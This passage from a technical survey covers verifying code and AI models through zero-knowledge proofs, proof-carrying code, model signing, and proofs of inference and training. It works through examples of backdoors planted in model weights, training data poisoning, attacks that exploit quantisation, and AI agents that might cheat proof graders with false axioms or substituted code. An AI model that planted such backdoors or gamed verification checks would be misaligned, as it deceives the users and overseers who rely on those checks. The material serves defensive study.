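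Maintainers would also be unable to see a contributor's record. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*, Torvalds wrote in 2011 that "*real* trust comes from people, not from signatures", and that looking at commits and emails had done the most to convince him that code was genuine.

A project could preserve that record by computing the tag from k and the project's name instead of the commit hash. All of Carla's contributions would then have the same tag, which would work as a pseudonym. Ben could judge her past work and block her if necessary. However, anyone who linked her to one contribution could link her to all of them. A good record under a pseudonym is also weak evidence of honesty, since the XZ attacker spent about two years building one.

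Another option is an anonymous blocklist. The project publishes the tag from the malicious commit, and every later contributor has to prove that their k doesn't produce it. This blocks the key without revealing its owner. The dissertation *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* presents one such blocklist system, SNARKBlock, and another system that tracks the reputations of anonymous users.

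If the project needs to know who made a commit, it can require each contributor to include an encrypted identity that a quorum of maintainers can decrypt. Group signatures, which Chaum and van Heyst introduced in 1991, let a single manager identify the signer. To avoid giving one person that power, the project could split the decryption key among five maintainers so that any three can use it together. Carla would encrypt her identity for this key, and her proof would show that the encrypted identity matched her entry in the tree. After a malicious commit, three maintainers could find out whose key was used to make it and look for other commits from that contributor's key.

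An attacker who compromises three members of the quorum can unmask every contributor, so the quorum itself becomes a target. If a thief used Carla's key, opening the identity would give the maintainers only Carla's name, though that is enough to revoke the key.

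## Proving that a program meets a specification

When contributors are anonymous, Ben has no track record to judge them by. A proof about the code would help, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the code. If someone proved that Ana's loading function never opens a network connection, Ben could rely on that even if Ana were a stranger or an attacker. He would still have to decide which properties to ask for.

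### Code that arrives with its own proof

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed that the supplier of a program should do the hard work of finding a proof, leaving the recipient with the easier work of checking it. The method has these steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It states, for example, which parts of memory the code may read and what must be true when the code finishes.
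2. The supplier runs a tool that turns the code and the policy into a logical formula, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The supplier finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the code.
4. The recipient computes the formula again from the code that arrived and checks every step of the proof.
5. If the proof passes, the recipient runs the code as often as needed without further checks.

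Suppose the policy lets Ana's function read only entries 0 to n − 1 of a list of n weights. For a line that reads entry i, she must prove the condition 0 ≤ i < n. She may be unable to do so if i comes from a file, but she can add a test that stops the program when i is out of range. The condition then becomes "if 0 ≤ i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n", which is trivial to prove. Necula suggests adding such tests where a proof is hard to find.

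Necula thought signatures were a weak basis for trust, because even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. A safety proof protects the recipient in both cases. It also protects against tampering, because altering the code usually breaks the proof, and any altered code that still passes the check obeys the policy.

The first tests used packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and select which network traffic an application receives. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) reported that checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters written in the usual interpreted language, which checks each memory access while the filter runs. But Necula doubted that people could prove programs of a realistic size this way, and hoped that compilers would one day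 produce the proofs as they translated the code.

### What zero knowledge adds

Proof-carrying code needs no cryptography, since Ben can check a public proof about public code himself. Zero knowledge adds only the ability to hide the code, the proof or both. A company could hide its code by running an ordinary proof checker inside a zkVM, with the overhead and flaws of zkVMs. Most researchers have instead looked for faster, specialised methods.

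Fang, Darais and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Knowledge Static Program Analysis*, started with static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. A taint analysis, for example, marks every value that might depend on a secret and checks whether a marked value can reach a public output. Fang and colleagues showed how to prove the result of such an analysis without revealing the program:

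| Analysis | Program | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | 2,000 lines | 29 minutes | 128 bytes | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Taint | 12,800 lines | 7 minutes | 282 KB | 66 seconds |

The two rows use different proof systems, which partly explains the differences.

These analyses are fast because they are rough. Cuéllar and colleagues describe a function that returns a secret bit if the bit is true and its opposite if the bit is false. The function always returns "true" and so reveals nothing, but many taint analyses would flag it because the result was computed from the secret. A company whose code was safe but contained such a function couldn't prove that it was safe.

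### Proving that no run breaks the rule

Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022) used a more precise method in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*. A tool translates the program into a formula whose solutions are the program's possible runs, then adds the condition that the run breaks the rule. If the combined formula has no solution, no run breaks the rule.

Suppose Ana's loading function stops at once if the weights file is missing. Further down, some leftover code would download the file if it were missing. Ben wants proof that the function never opens a network connection. Let m mean that the file is missing, r that the run reaches the leftover code, and n that the function opens a connection. The program gives three statements:

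- not n, or r (the function connects only in the leftover code)
- not n, or m (it connects only if the file is missing)
- not r, or not m (it doesn't reach the leftover code if the file is missing)

The fourth statement, n, is the breach. A method called resolution combines two statements when one contains a variable and the other contains its opposite. It drops that variable and keeps the rest:

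| Step | Statements combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "n" and "not n, or r" | r |
| 2 | "n" and "not n, or m" | m |
| 3 | "r" and "not r, or not m" | not m |
| 4 | "m" and "not m" | Contradiction |

The four statements can't all be true, so the function never opens a connection. Luo and colleagues prove in zero knowledge that a list of such steps is valid. The proof reveals how many steps there are and an upper limit on the length of the statements, but not the steps themselves. A company that sells code analysis might want this because its proofs could otherwise reveal its methods.

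Each of the Linux and Windows drivers tested took less than five minutes to verify. Some programs that calculate with decimal fractions took up to three hours, and one ran out of memory.

However, the translation follows each loop for only a fixed number of rounds, between 6 and 26 in the driver tests. Luo and colleagues point out that a small number is usually enough to test a program's properties. That is reasonable for accidental bugs, but a malicious contributor who knew the limit was 26 could write harmful code that runs only in round 27.

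### Forging a proof about a secret program

Luo and colleagues assumed that the verifier could see the formula, and left secret programs to future work. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) explains why simply hiding the formula doesn't work. A dishonest company could add the statements "x" and "not x" to it. The formula would then be contradictory whatever the program did, so the company could prove that its malware was safe.

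The fix is to split the formula into a secret part, which describes the product, and a public part, which describes a breach of the rule. The company must prove that the secret part has a solution on its own and that the two parts share only the agreed inputs and outputs. The contradiction must then come from a conflict between the product and the breach.

Shen and colleagues applied this to chip designs. A seller proves that a secret circuit matches the output of a public reference design for every input. The buyer receives the design when the sale is complete and can check that it matches the seller's cryptographic commitment. The method covers circuits without memory, whose output depends only on the current input. Most software keeps data from one step to the next, so it needs a different method.

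### Zero-knowledge model checking

Model checking means verifying that every possible run of a system meets a specification, including runs that never end. It treats the system as a set of states, each giving a value to every variable, and a list of possible steps between them. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for a company to do this for a system it keeps secret. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the system, the specification and a certificate, then proves that the certificate is valid for the committed system.

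The main part of the certificate is a ranking function, which gives each state a number. Suppose the company that sells a private version of the example project has a component that reads weights from a slow disk and may retry once. The specification is that it never waits forever. This simplified version has four states:

| Number | State | Possible next states (secret) | Rank (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
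| 0 | First wait | Second wait, Done | 2 |
| 1 | Second wait | Done, Failed | 1 |
| 2 | Done | Done | 0 |
| 3 | Failed | Failed | 0 |

Every step from a waiting state must lower the rank. Ranks are whole numbers and can't go below 0, so the component can't wait for more than two steps in a row.

Customers can't see the third column, but they can work out from the ranks which steps would break the rule. These are the steps from a waiting state to a state of equal or higher rank: from the first wait to itself, from the second wait to the first, and from the second wait to itself. The company has to prove that its secret list contains none of them.

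To do so, it gives each of the 16 conceivable steps a number. The step from state s to state t gets the number 4s + t, so the forbidden steps are 0, 4 and 5. The company then finds a polynomial p that equals 1 at the number of every step the component can take and 0 at the others. It publishes a commitment to p and proves that p(0), p(4) and p(5) are all 0. This is the case exactly when some polynomial q satisfies

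p(x) = x(x − 4)(x − 5) × q(x)

The company proves that q exists without revealing p. If the component could stay in its second wait, p(5) would be 1 and no such q would exist. The proof consists of two elliptic-curve points regardless of the number of states, but it requires a trusted setup.

This explicit method has to consider every pair of states, so doubling the number of states quadruples the number of conceivable steps. Berrang and colleagues also have a symbolic method, which describes the steps with inequalities. Let x be the number of attempts left before a step and y the number left afterwards. The component obeys y ≤ x − 1, and a breach would mean x ≤ y. Adding the two inequalities gives

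x + y ≤ x + y − 1

which simplifies to 0 ≤ −1 and is impossible. In general, the prover may have to multiply the inequalities by various numbers before adding them, and it keeps those numbers secret. The same argument covers a component with two attempts or two million.

The certificate can reveal information about the system. In the example, customers learn from the ranks that the component waits at most twice. Berrang and colleagues warn that a very detailed specification or certificate could let someone reconstruct the whole system, and they leave how to prevent such leaks as an open problem.

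The proof also applies only to the committed model. The company could commit to the four harmless states above and ship a program that does something else. It could also commit to a model with no steps, which never breaks the rule because it never does anything. Customers therefore need separate evidence that the model matches the program on their computers.

### How large a system can be

Berrang and colleagues tested both methods on a server with 32 processor cores and a time limit of two hours. The explicit method could handle about 2¹² states, or roughly 4,000, and the symbolic method about 2²¹, or two million. The times below include preparation, proving and checking:

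| System | States | Explicit method | Symbolic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a connection, with retries | 390 | 19 seconds | Just over a minute |
| Requesting a network address, short waits | 3,600 | 36 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Requesting a network address, long waits | 2 million | Not attempted | 29 minutes |
| Sharing a processor among five programs | 1,200 | 34 minutes | Out of memory |

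The two middle rows show that the number of states has little effect on the symbolic method. The method depends on the number of conditions to prove, which was 2,847 for both versions of the address request and 38,427 for the processor-sharing system.

These systems are very small compared with ordinary software. Twelve yes/no settings already have 4,096 combinations, and a single 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible values. The explicit method therefore suits something like a hardware controller or the retry logic in the example. The symbolic method can handle larger numbers, but only if linear inequalities describe every step, so the system can't multiply two variables. Code that parses a weights file or calls other packages doesn't fit this form. Someone would first have to write a simplified model of it, and could leave out the harmful part by mistake or on purpose.

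### Proving that a flaw exists

A proof that a program is safe has to cover every run, while a proof that it has a flaw needs only one run that triggers the flaw. This is why Cheesecloth, a tool by Cuéllar and colleagues for proving that a vulnerability exists, could handle much larger programs. For the image converter GRIT, the run was about 5,000 steps long and the proof took under four minutes. For OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw, the run had 1.3 million steps, the proof took almost 37 hours, and the prover and verifier exchanged 460 GB of data.

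Someone still had to specify what counts as a flaw. For OpenSSL, Cuéllar and colleagues marked each password with the connection it came from and proved that marked data could leave through a different connection. Their proof revealed a limit on the number of steps but not which part of OpenSSL was at fault.

### Proving that two patterns are equivalent

An update may also be meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. In *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, Kolesar, Ali and colleagues (2025) prove this for regular expressions, patterns programs use to recognise text. For example, the pattern (a\*a)\* is more complicated than a\*, but both accept any number of a's, including none.

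The proof examines what each pattern will accept after reading one letter. After an a, the pattern a\* is unchanged, and the longer pattern turns into a third pattern, which stays the same after every further a. Both sides accept the empty text at every stage and reject any letter other than a, so they always accept the same texts. The tool, called Crêpe, checks such a proof without revealing either pattern. It checked 84% of several hundred proofs within 15 seconds each.

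A company might use this to replace a slow pattern with a fast one. Given 60 a's followed by a b, a common matching method tries at least a billion routes through (a\*a)\* before rejecting the text, but only one through a\*. In 2019 a pattern with this kind of problem took the internet company Cloudflare offline for 27 minutes.

But an attacker could make the reverse change, replacing a\* with (a\*a)\*, and supply a valid proof that the two patterns accept the same texts. The update would let anyone freeze the program with a short message, because the proof doesn't cover how long matching takes.

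### A harmful change that obeys the rule

The same gap exists for every specification. Suppose Ben accepts a new loading function only if it comes with a proof that it never opens a network connection. A malicious contributor (attacker 5) submits a version that writes a .pth file into the user's Python folder, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 did. The next time Python starts, the code in that file sends the user's passwords to the attacker. The proof is still valid, because the loading function itself never opened a connection.

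Ben could respond by adding more rules. Each column in this table includes the rules to its left:

| What the new function does | No network connections | No writing to files | Returns exactly the weights in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends passwords to the attacker | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Writes a .pth file that sends them later | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Changes a few weights while loading them | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
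| Takes an hour to load the weights | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A better approach is to list what the function may do and forbid everything else. Ben could specify that it may read one file, return the contents and do nothing more. This would block many attacks that he hadn't thought of. It works because loading a file is simple. The evaluation script is harder to restrict because it may have to start other programs, save results and contact a model over the network, and an attacker could misuse any of these permissions. Even the strictest specification for the loading function would allow it to load a model with a backdoor in its weights. Checking the properties of trained models requires other methods.

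Hiding the code makes gaps in the specification more dangerous. If the function is public, a reviewer can still notice a line that writes a .pth file, even if the specification doesn't forbid it. A customer who receives only a zero-knowledge proof can't inspect the code for harm that the specification doesn't cover.

An attacker may also try to change the specification. A pull request could include a new function, a slightly weaker specification and a correct proof that the function meets it. The project should therefore protect its specifications at least as strictly as its code, for example by requiring an extra approval for changes to the folder that contains them.

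### AI agents that write proofs

In 1997, Necula saw finding proofs as the main obstacle, and AI agents have since made it much easier. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents took six weeks to port the C compiler CompCert from one proof language, Rocq, to another, Lean, whose software checks every step of a proof. CompCert has a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates, so a proof about source code can carry over to the compiled program.

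*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tests whether agents can write both the code and the proofs for whole repositories. It has 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications, and 30 of the projects come from widely used Python libraries. In August 2026 the best agent fully solved 27 of the 43. For ten projects, no agent produced a full solution, mostly because the specifications involved several parts of the program at once. Newer agents will probably do better.

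A solved project doesn't make the original Python library safe, though. Ye and colleagues translated parts of each library into Lean, so the proofs cover the translation, not the code users install. The example project would have to rewrite its loading function in a language that supports proofs, or find a reliable way to connect the Python version to the verified one.

The specifications must also be correct. In one example from Vero, a bank's specification requires every new account to start with a balance of zero. On its own, this would allow a function that opens the account and empties all the others. Vero's designers therefore gave each function from the Python libraries several specifications, which agents drafted and people reviewed. Some errors still got through, and the designers found several by letting agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference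 code was wrong. *CompCert4Lean* similarly warns that Lean will accept a correct proof of an incorrectly translated statement.

This kind of audit can reveal that a specification contradicts itself, but not that it is too weak, like the ban on network connections. AI agents could suggest missing rules, and Ben would find a page of rules easier to review than thousands of lines of code. He would still have to judge whether the rules covered everything he cared about.

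A project that accepted proofs from strangers would also have to guard against dishonest ones. Lean lets a programmer add axioms, which it accepts without proof, and a contributor who adds a false one can prove anything. A programmer can also attach separate executable code to a definition, so that the proof covers one function while the computer runs another. The project would need the same protections as Vero's grader, which allows only approved axioms and looks for this kind of substitution, because agents might use such tricks to cheat.

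For some updates, the old program can serve as the specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that make a program faster and prove that the new version is equivalent to the old one. Ana's original fix, which only made the loading function faster, is a good candidate. If both versions were in Lean, an agent could try to prove that they return the same weights for every file, and Ben wouldn't have to write any rules about the contents. The proof would have to cover side effects such as writing files, and any backdoor in the old version would remain. The method also can't approve new features, because they are supposed to change what the program does.

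## Updates to model weights

Even if the loading function returns exactly the weights in the file, as Ben's strictest specification requires, the weights may contain a backdoor. Ben can't look for it by reading the changes, as he would with code, because retraining a model may slightly alter nearly every number in the file.

### A backdoor in five numbers

A model can behave normally on almost every input and misbehave only on those an attacker has chosen. Suppose the example project uses a small neural network to score proposed commits and flags any that score above zero as suspicious. An attacker picks three rare words and adds one artificial neuron, which computes

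h = max(0, t₁ + t₂ + t₃ − 2)

Each t is 1 if the commit contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker also makes the network subtract 100 × h from its score. If a commit contains two or fewer of the words, h is 0 and the score is unchanged. If it contains all three, h is 1 and the score falls by 100, so even a very suspicious commit passes.

The whole backdoor is five numbers: three 1s, the −2 and the −100. If each word independently appears in one commit in 10,000, all three appear together in one commit in a trillion, so random tests would almost never trigger it. A reviewer might notice an extra neuron in such a small network. But large models have billions of unlabelled numbers, and an attacker can spread a backdoor across them by training the model on a few chosen examples.

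### Weights files that run code

A weights file can be dangerous even when the weights are harmless. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, has traditionally saved them with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and an instruction can call a Python function. An attacker can add a call that downloads and runs malware as soon as someone loads the file.

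Hugging Face developed the safetensors format in 2022 as an alternative to formats that can run code when loaded. A safetensors file contains a header, which gives the name, dimensions and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only copies data and has no instructions to run. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that only 6.6% of the models released with weights used this format. This figure counts models rather than downloads, so it doesn't show how often people load the riskier formats.

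Safetensors does not prevent or detect a backdoor in the weights. Some models also come with Python code that defines their structure, and Ben would have to review that code like any other.

### Signing a model

The simplest protection against tampering is a signature on the whole model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for this. If Carla signs the example project's model, her software first makes a manifest, which lists every file with its hash (shortened and invented here):

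| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| First part of the weights | 7c1e… |
| Second part of the weights | 03da… |
| Configuration | e95b… |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model | 41f8… |

The software then signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's files don't change. Carla can use a long-lived key or Sigstore's keyless signing, which also adds an entry to a public transparency log. A user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature comes from the expected signer. Because one signature covers all the files, an attacker can't combine genuine weights and tokenizer files from different versions.

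Google recommends signing the model during training and verifying the signature each time the model changes hands, including when another team uses it for further training. This assumes that nobody has compromised the training machines. If someone has, the signed model may already contain a backdoor.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that Google's hub Kaggle has integrated the signing format. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how Hugging Face and PyTorch could build in signing, so that saving a model would also sign it. There is no known count of signed models across the hubs in 2026.

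Users also have to notice whose signature they are checking. NVIDIA's catalogue shows a "Signed" badge on its copy of Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. The signature verifies with NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA published this copy. Users still rely on NVIDIA to have received the right files from Meta. NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from its server, so new users also have to trust that server.

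### The compressed copy that people run

Many people who run models on their own computers download a quantised copy instead of the files that the developer signed. Quantising rounds the weights, often to about four bits each, so that they take up less space. The person who does this is usually not the developer. They can sign their copy, but the signature doesn't show that the copy was made from the developer's weights.

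To check this, someone else would have to repeat the rounding and get an identical file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded all the information needed, because none described the software environment that produced the file. The file's exact contents depend on details such as how the compiler combines a multiplication with an addition.

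For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing compiler setting and, for some models, how each part was rounded. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave the same output on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If publishers used this setting and recorded their inputs, users could detect a tampered copy by comparing hashes.

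That would still leave an attack by whoever supplies the original weights. Suppose the rounding keeps one decimal place, so everything from 0.25 up to 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker first finds rounded weights that make the model misbehave, then adjusts the original weights, without changing what they round to, until the unrounded model behaves well. Anyone who tests the original finds nothing wrong, and an honest person who quantises it produces the harmful version. Repeating the rounding can't expose this attack, because the rounding was done correctly. Sharif's draft internet standard for signed AI records cites research from 2025 in which an attack on quantised models succeeded 88.7% of the time.

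### Proving which model answered

Most people who use large models send their questions to a company's server, so they don't have the weights and can't hash them. The company could secretly switch to a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that an attacker could tamper with the replies on their way to the user.

A proof of inference addresses both problems. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights and later proves that a reply is what those weights produce for the user's question. If the company updates the model, it has to publish a new commitment, so it can't make the change secretly.

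Such proofs now work for much larger models than they did a few months ago. In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) said that existing systems reached about 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. By November, Anthropic's FlashProve could handle a model with 400.7 billion parameters, although that model uses only 16.15 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

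The table gives results from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so their times aren't directly comparable.

| System | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
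| zkLLM | 7 billion | One inference | 388 seconds | 183 KB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | One token that follows 1,024 others | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Seal, Then Sample | 1.1 billion | All 47 parts of a calculation on up to 8 tokens | 1,256 seconds | 26 MiB | No |
| Seal, Then Sample | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of a calculation on up to 8 tokens | 1,259 seconds | 4.3 MiB | No |

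Zero-knowledge proofs are still slow and expensive for everyday use. Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and estimates the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. A company might accept that for an occasional audit but not for every reply.

Another difficulty is that these systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, which they round at every step. Sable's whole-number version of its 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A company has to serve the whole-number version for the proof to describe what its customers receive.

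*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by checking the server's actual floating-point computation, with an allowance for rounding. To limit the work, it checks only random samples. Its default settings guarantee detection only of large deviations, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

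Sampling is also why the 70-billion-parameter proof in the table takes relatively little computation. The proof always covers the first and last parts of the calculation, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 is wrong, each audit has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of catching it, so a 50% chance of catching it would take 37 independent audits.

The random choice must also come from outside the server. Lim and Yong show that if the choice depends only on the server's own commitments, a dishonest server can change a commitment and draw again until the sample misses the false part. In their test on a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

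### Checking without a full proof

CommitLLM is a cheaper system for models with public weights. According to LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, it works as follows:

1. The server answers normally and returns a short receipt, which commits it to the details of the calculation.
2. If the user challenges the reply, the server reveals the data needed to check it.
3. The user's computer compares this data with the receipt, the committed weights and the stated settings.

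CommitLLM adds 12 to 14% to the server's work, according to the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed it with the company LambdaClass. A routine check of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor, so a 1,000-token reply would take 1.3 seconds to check.

A classic method called Freivalds' algorithm shows how checking can cost so much less than repeating the calculation. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a table of weights W by a list of numbers x. Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x is (5, 6). The right answer, y, is (17, 39). The user secretly picks random numbers, say r = (2, 1), and combines the rows of W in those proportions:

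2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (3, 4) = (5, 8)

The user then compares two sums:

5 × 5 + 8 × 6 = 73

2 × 17 + 1 × 39 = 73

If the server had returned (17, 40), the second sum would have been 74. The user can prepare (5, 8) once and reuse it for every x, as long as the server never learns r. For a table with 8,192 rows and columns, each check then takes 16,384 multiplications instead of 67 million. If the random numbers are drawn from a large range, a wrong answer almost never passes.

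CommitLLM is still under development, doesn't suit a company with secret weights, and can't detect a false reply that nobody challenges. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method with a similar trade-off, in which the user checks only the values along a path through the network. This takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM's proof, but the user has to download about 3.4 MB.

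All these methods would accept replies from a committed model with a backdoor, because the replies really do come from that model.

### Proving a test score

Before a project adopts new weights, its maintainers want to know how well they work. If the weights are private, the supplier can prove a test score instead of revealing them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a procedure that prevents the supplier from tailoring the model to the test:

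1. The auditor chooses how to measure performance.
2. The supplier commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the supplier.
4. The supplier runs the model and proves the score.

The usual measure is how much probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Suppose it gave three correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is the sum of their negative logarithms:

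ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8 = 6 × ln 2 ≈ 4.16

A lower loss is better. The auditor can instead ask for proof that the new weights do better than the old ones, or that the model refuses certain dangerous requests.

Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. Checking took less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of the main operations, so a complete proof could take longer.

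The score measures the model's performance only on the texts in the test. A test of 10,000 random texts would have about one chance in 100 million of including the three-word trigger from the earlier example, so the supplier could prove an excellent score for a model with that backdoor.

### Proving how a model was trained

A more ambitious proof covers the training itself. It shows that a stated procedure, applied to committed data, produced the committed weights. In each training cycle, the model processes some examples, then the software works out how each weight affected the error and adjusts the weights slightly. The largest runs repeat this cycle millions of times, and a full proof has to cover every cycle.

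Liang and colleagues cite the system Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove one training cycle for an image-recognition network. At that speed, a run of 100,000 cycles would take nearly three years to prove. VeriLoRA can prove a training step for a language model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds, but it covers only fine-tuning that changes a small set of extra weights.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a less computationally intensive test, called vTune, for customers who pay someone to fine-tune a model. The customer hides a few harmless backdoors in the training data and later checks whether the model responds to them. This gives statistical evidence that the supplier used the data, but doesn't show which training method the supplier used.

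For the largest models, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving random samples of the training run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the data and the initial weights.
2. At each step, the developer's machines publish Merkle roots of selected intermediate results. Independent devices record hashes of the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent a record of a run that never happened.
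3. Once the developer can no longer change these records, an auditor chooses a random step and random values within it.
4. The developer repeats that step and uses a zkVM to prove that the chosen values match the records and follow from the stated procedure.

Unlike most earlier systems, this one would check the floating-point arithmetic the machines actually performed. It would also keep the model's structure secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that recording the run would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of the extra cost comes from making the machines produce identical results each time they repeat a calculation.

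Nobody has built the full system. The proposal estimates that a deployable prototype would take about three years and lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the step that calculates each weight's effect on the error. According to the proposal, nobody has done this for a network with even a million parameters. This claim presumably refers to floating-point calculations, since VeriLoRA has proved the step for larger models using whole numbers.

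The design is better at catching widespread errors than rare ones. For each calculation it checks, the auditor samples 4,605 results. If 1% of the results are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If one in a million is wrong, that chance is 99.5%. The design therefore suits the proposal's first intended use, enforcing limits on computing power, better than it suits finding backdoors, because a backdoor may need only a few altered numbers.

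Balan and colleagues set out a framework for connecting such proofs across data collection, training, testing, use of the model and the removal of unwanted data from it. Each proof has to start from exactly what the previous one produced. Otherwise a company could prove that it trained one model properly and then prove that its replies came from a different one. In 2025 they knew of no system that covered the whole chain. The weakest stage was turning raw data into training data, which existing tools couldn't fully verify.

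### A valid proof of training on poisoned data

Even a complete chain wouldn't show that the data was safe. Suppose the example project trains a simpler filter for suspicious commits. Each word's score is the number of malicious training examples that contain it minus the number of safe ones that do. The filter adds up the scores of the words in a new commit and flags the commit if the total is above zero.

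The word "socket" appears in 40 malicious examples and 10 safe ones, so it scores 30. A dishonest contributor adds 50 harmless examples, correctly labelled as safe, that all contain the meaningless word "zq7", which therefore scores −50. A malicious commit that contains both words, and no others that affect the score, now gets −20 and passes. Ordinary commits don't contain "zq7", so their scores stay the same.

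Let D be the data, including the 50 poisoned examples, and let W be the resulting weights. The project publishes the hash of D and proves the statement

W = the result of applying the stated procedure to D

The project followed the procedure exactly, so the statement is true. The proof for the poisoned model is valid, and soundness offers no protection.

Large models can be poisoned with very little data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used about 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size. The backdoor only made the models produce nonsense after a trigger phrase, so more harmful behaviour might need more documents. Sharif cites the figure of 250 as a reason to keep signed records of training data.

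Checking a random sample of the data probably wouldn't reveal so few poisoned documents. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, a sample of 10,000 has about a 0.25% chance of including one. A project could instead require every document to carry a signature from an approved source, which would keep out documents from strangers but not poisoned documents from a dishonest approved source. After an attack, a project that has committed to its data can still prove whether a particular document was in the training set, and then retrain without it.

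### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding a backdoor in a finished model can be infeasible. They considered a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

Their first method works for any classifier. The company adds a check that treats part of the input, such as the least significant digits of an image's pixel values, as a digital signature on the rest. The model gives whatever answer the company wants if the signature is valid, and the normal answer otherwise. To find an input on which the backdoor has any effect, a tester would have to forge a signature. The method assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. However, the guarantee applies only to testers who can't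 see inside the model, since someone who studied its structure might find the check.

The second method withstands a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a particular kind of model. The software first draws random lists of numbers, g₁, g₂ and so on, and random offsets b₁, b₂ and so on. Training then chooses only the weights w in the score

f(x) = w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

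Here g₁·x means multiplying the matching entries of g₁ and x and adding the results. The model puts x in one category if the score is positive and in the other if it is negative.

The dishonest company picks a secret list s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, apart from whole turns that make no difference. A half-turn changes the sign of a cosine, so

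f(x + s) ≈ −f(x)

Anyone who knows s can therefore reverse the model's decision on almost any input. To anyone without s, the doctored lists look like ordinary random ones. The proof assumes that no efficient program can tell the two apart, which holds if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Several modern encryption methods rely on similar assumptions.

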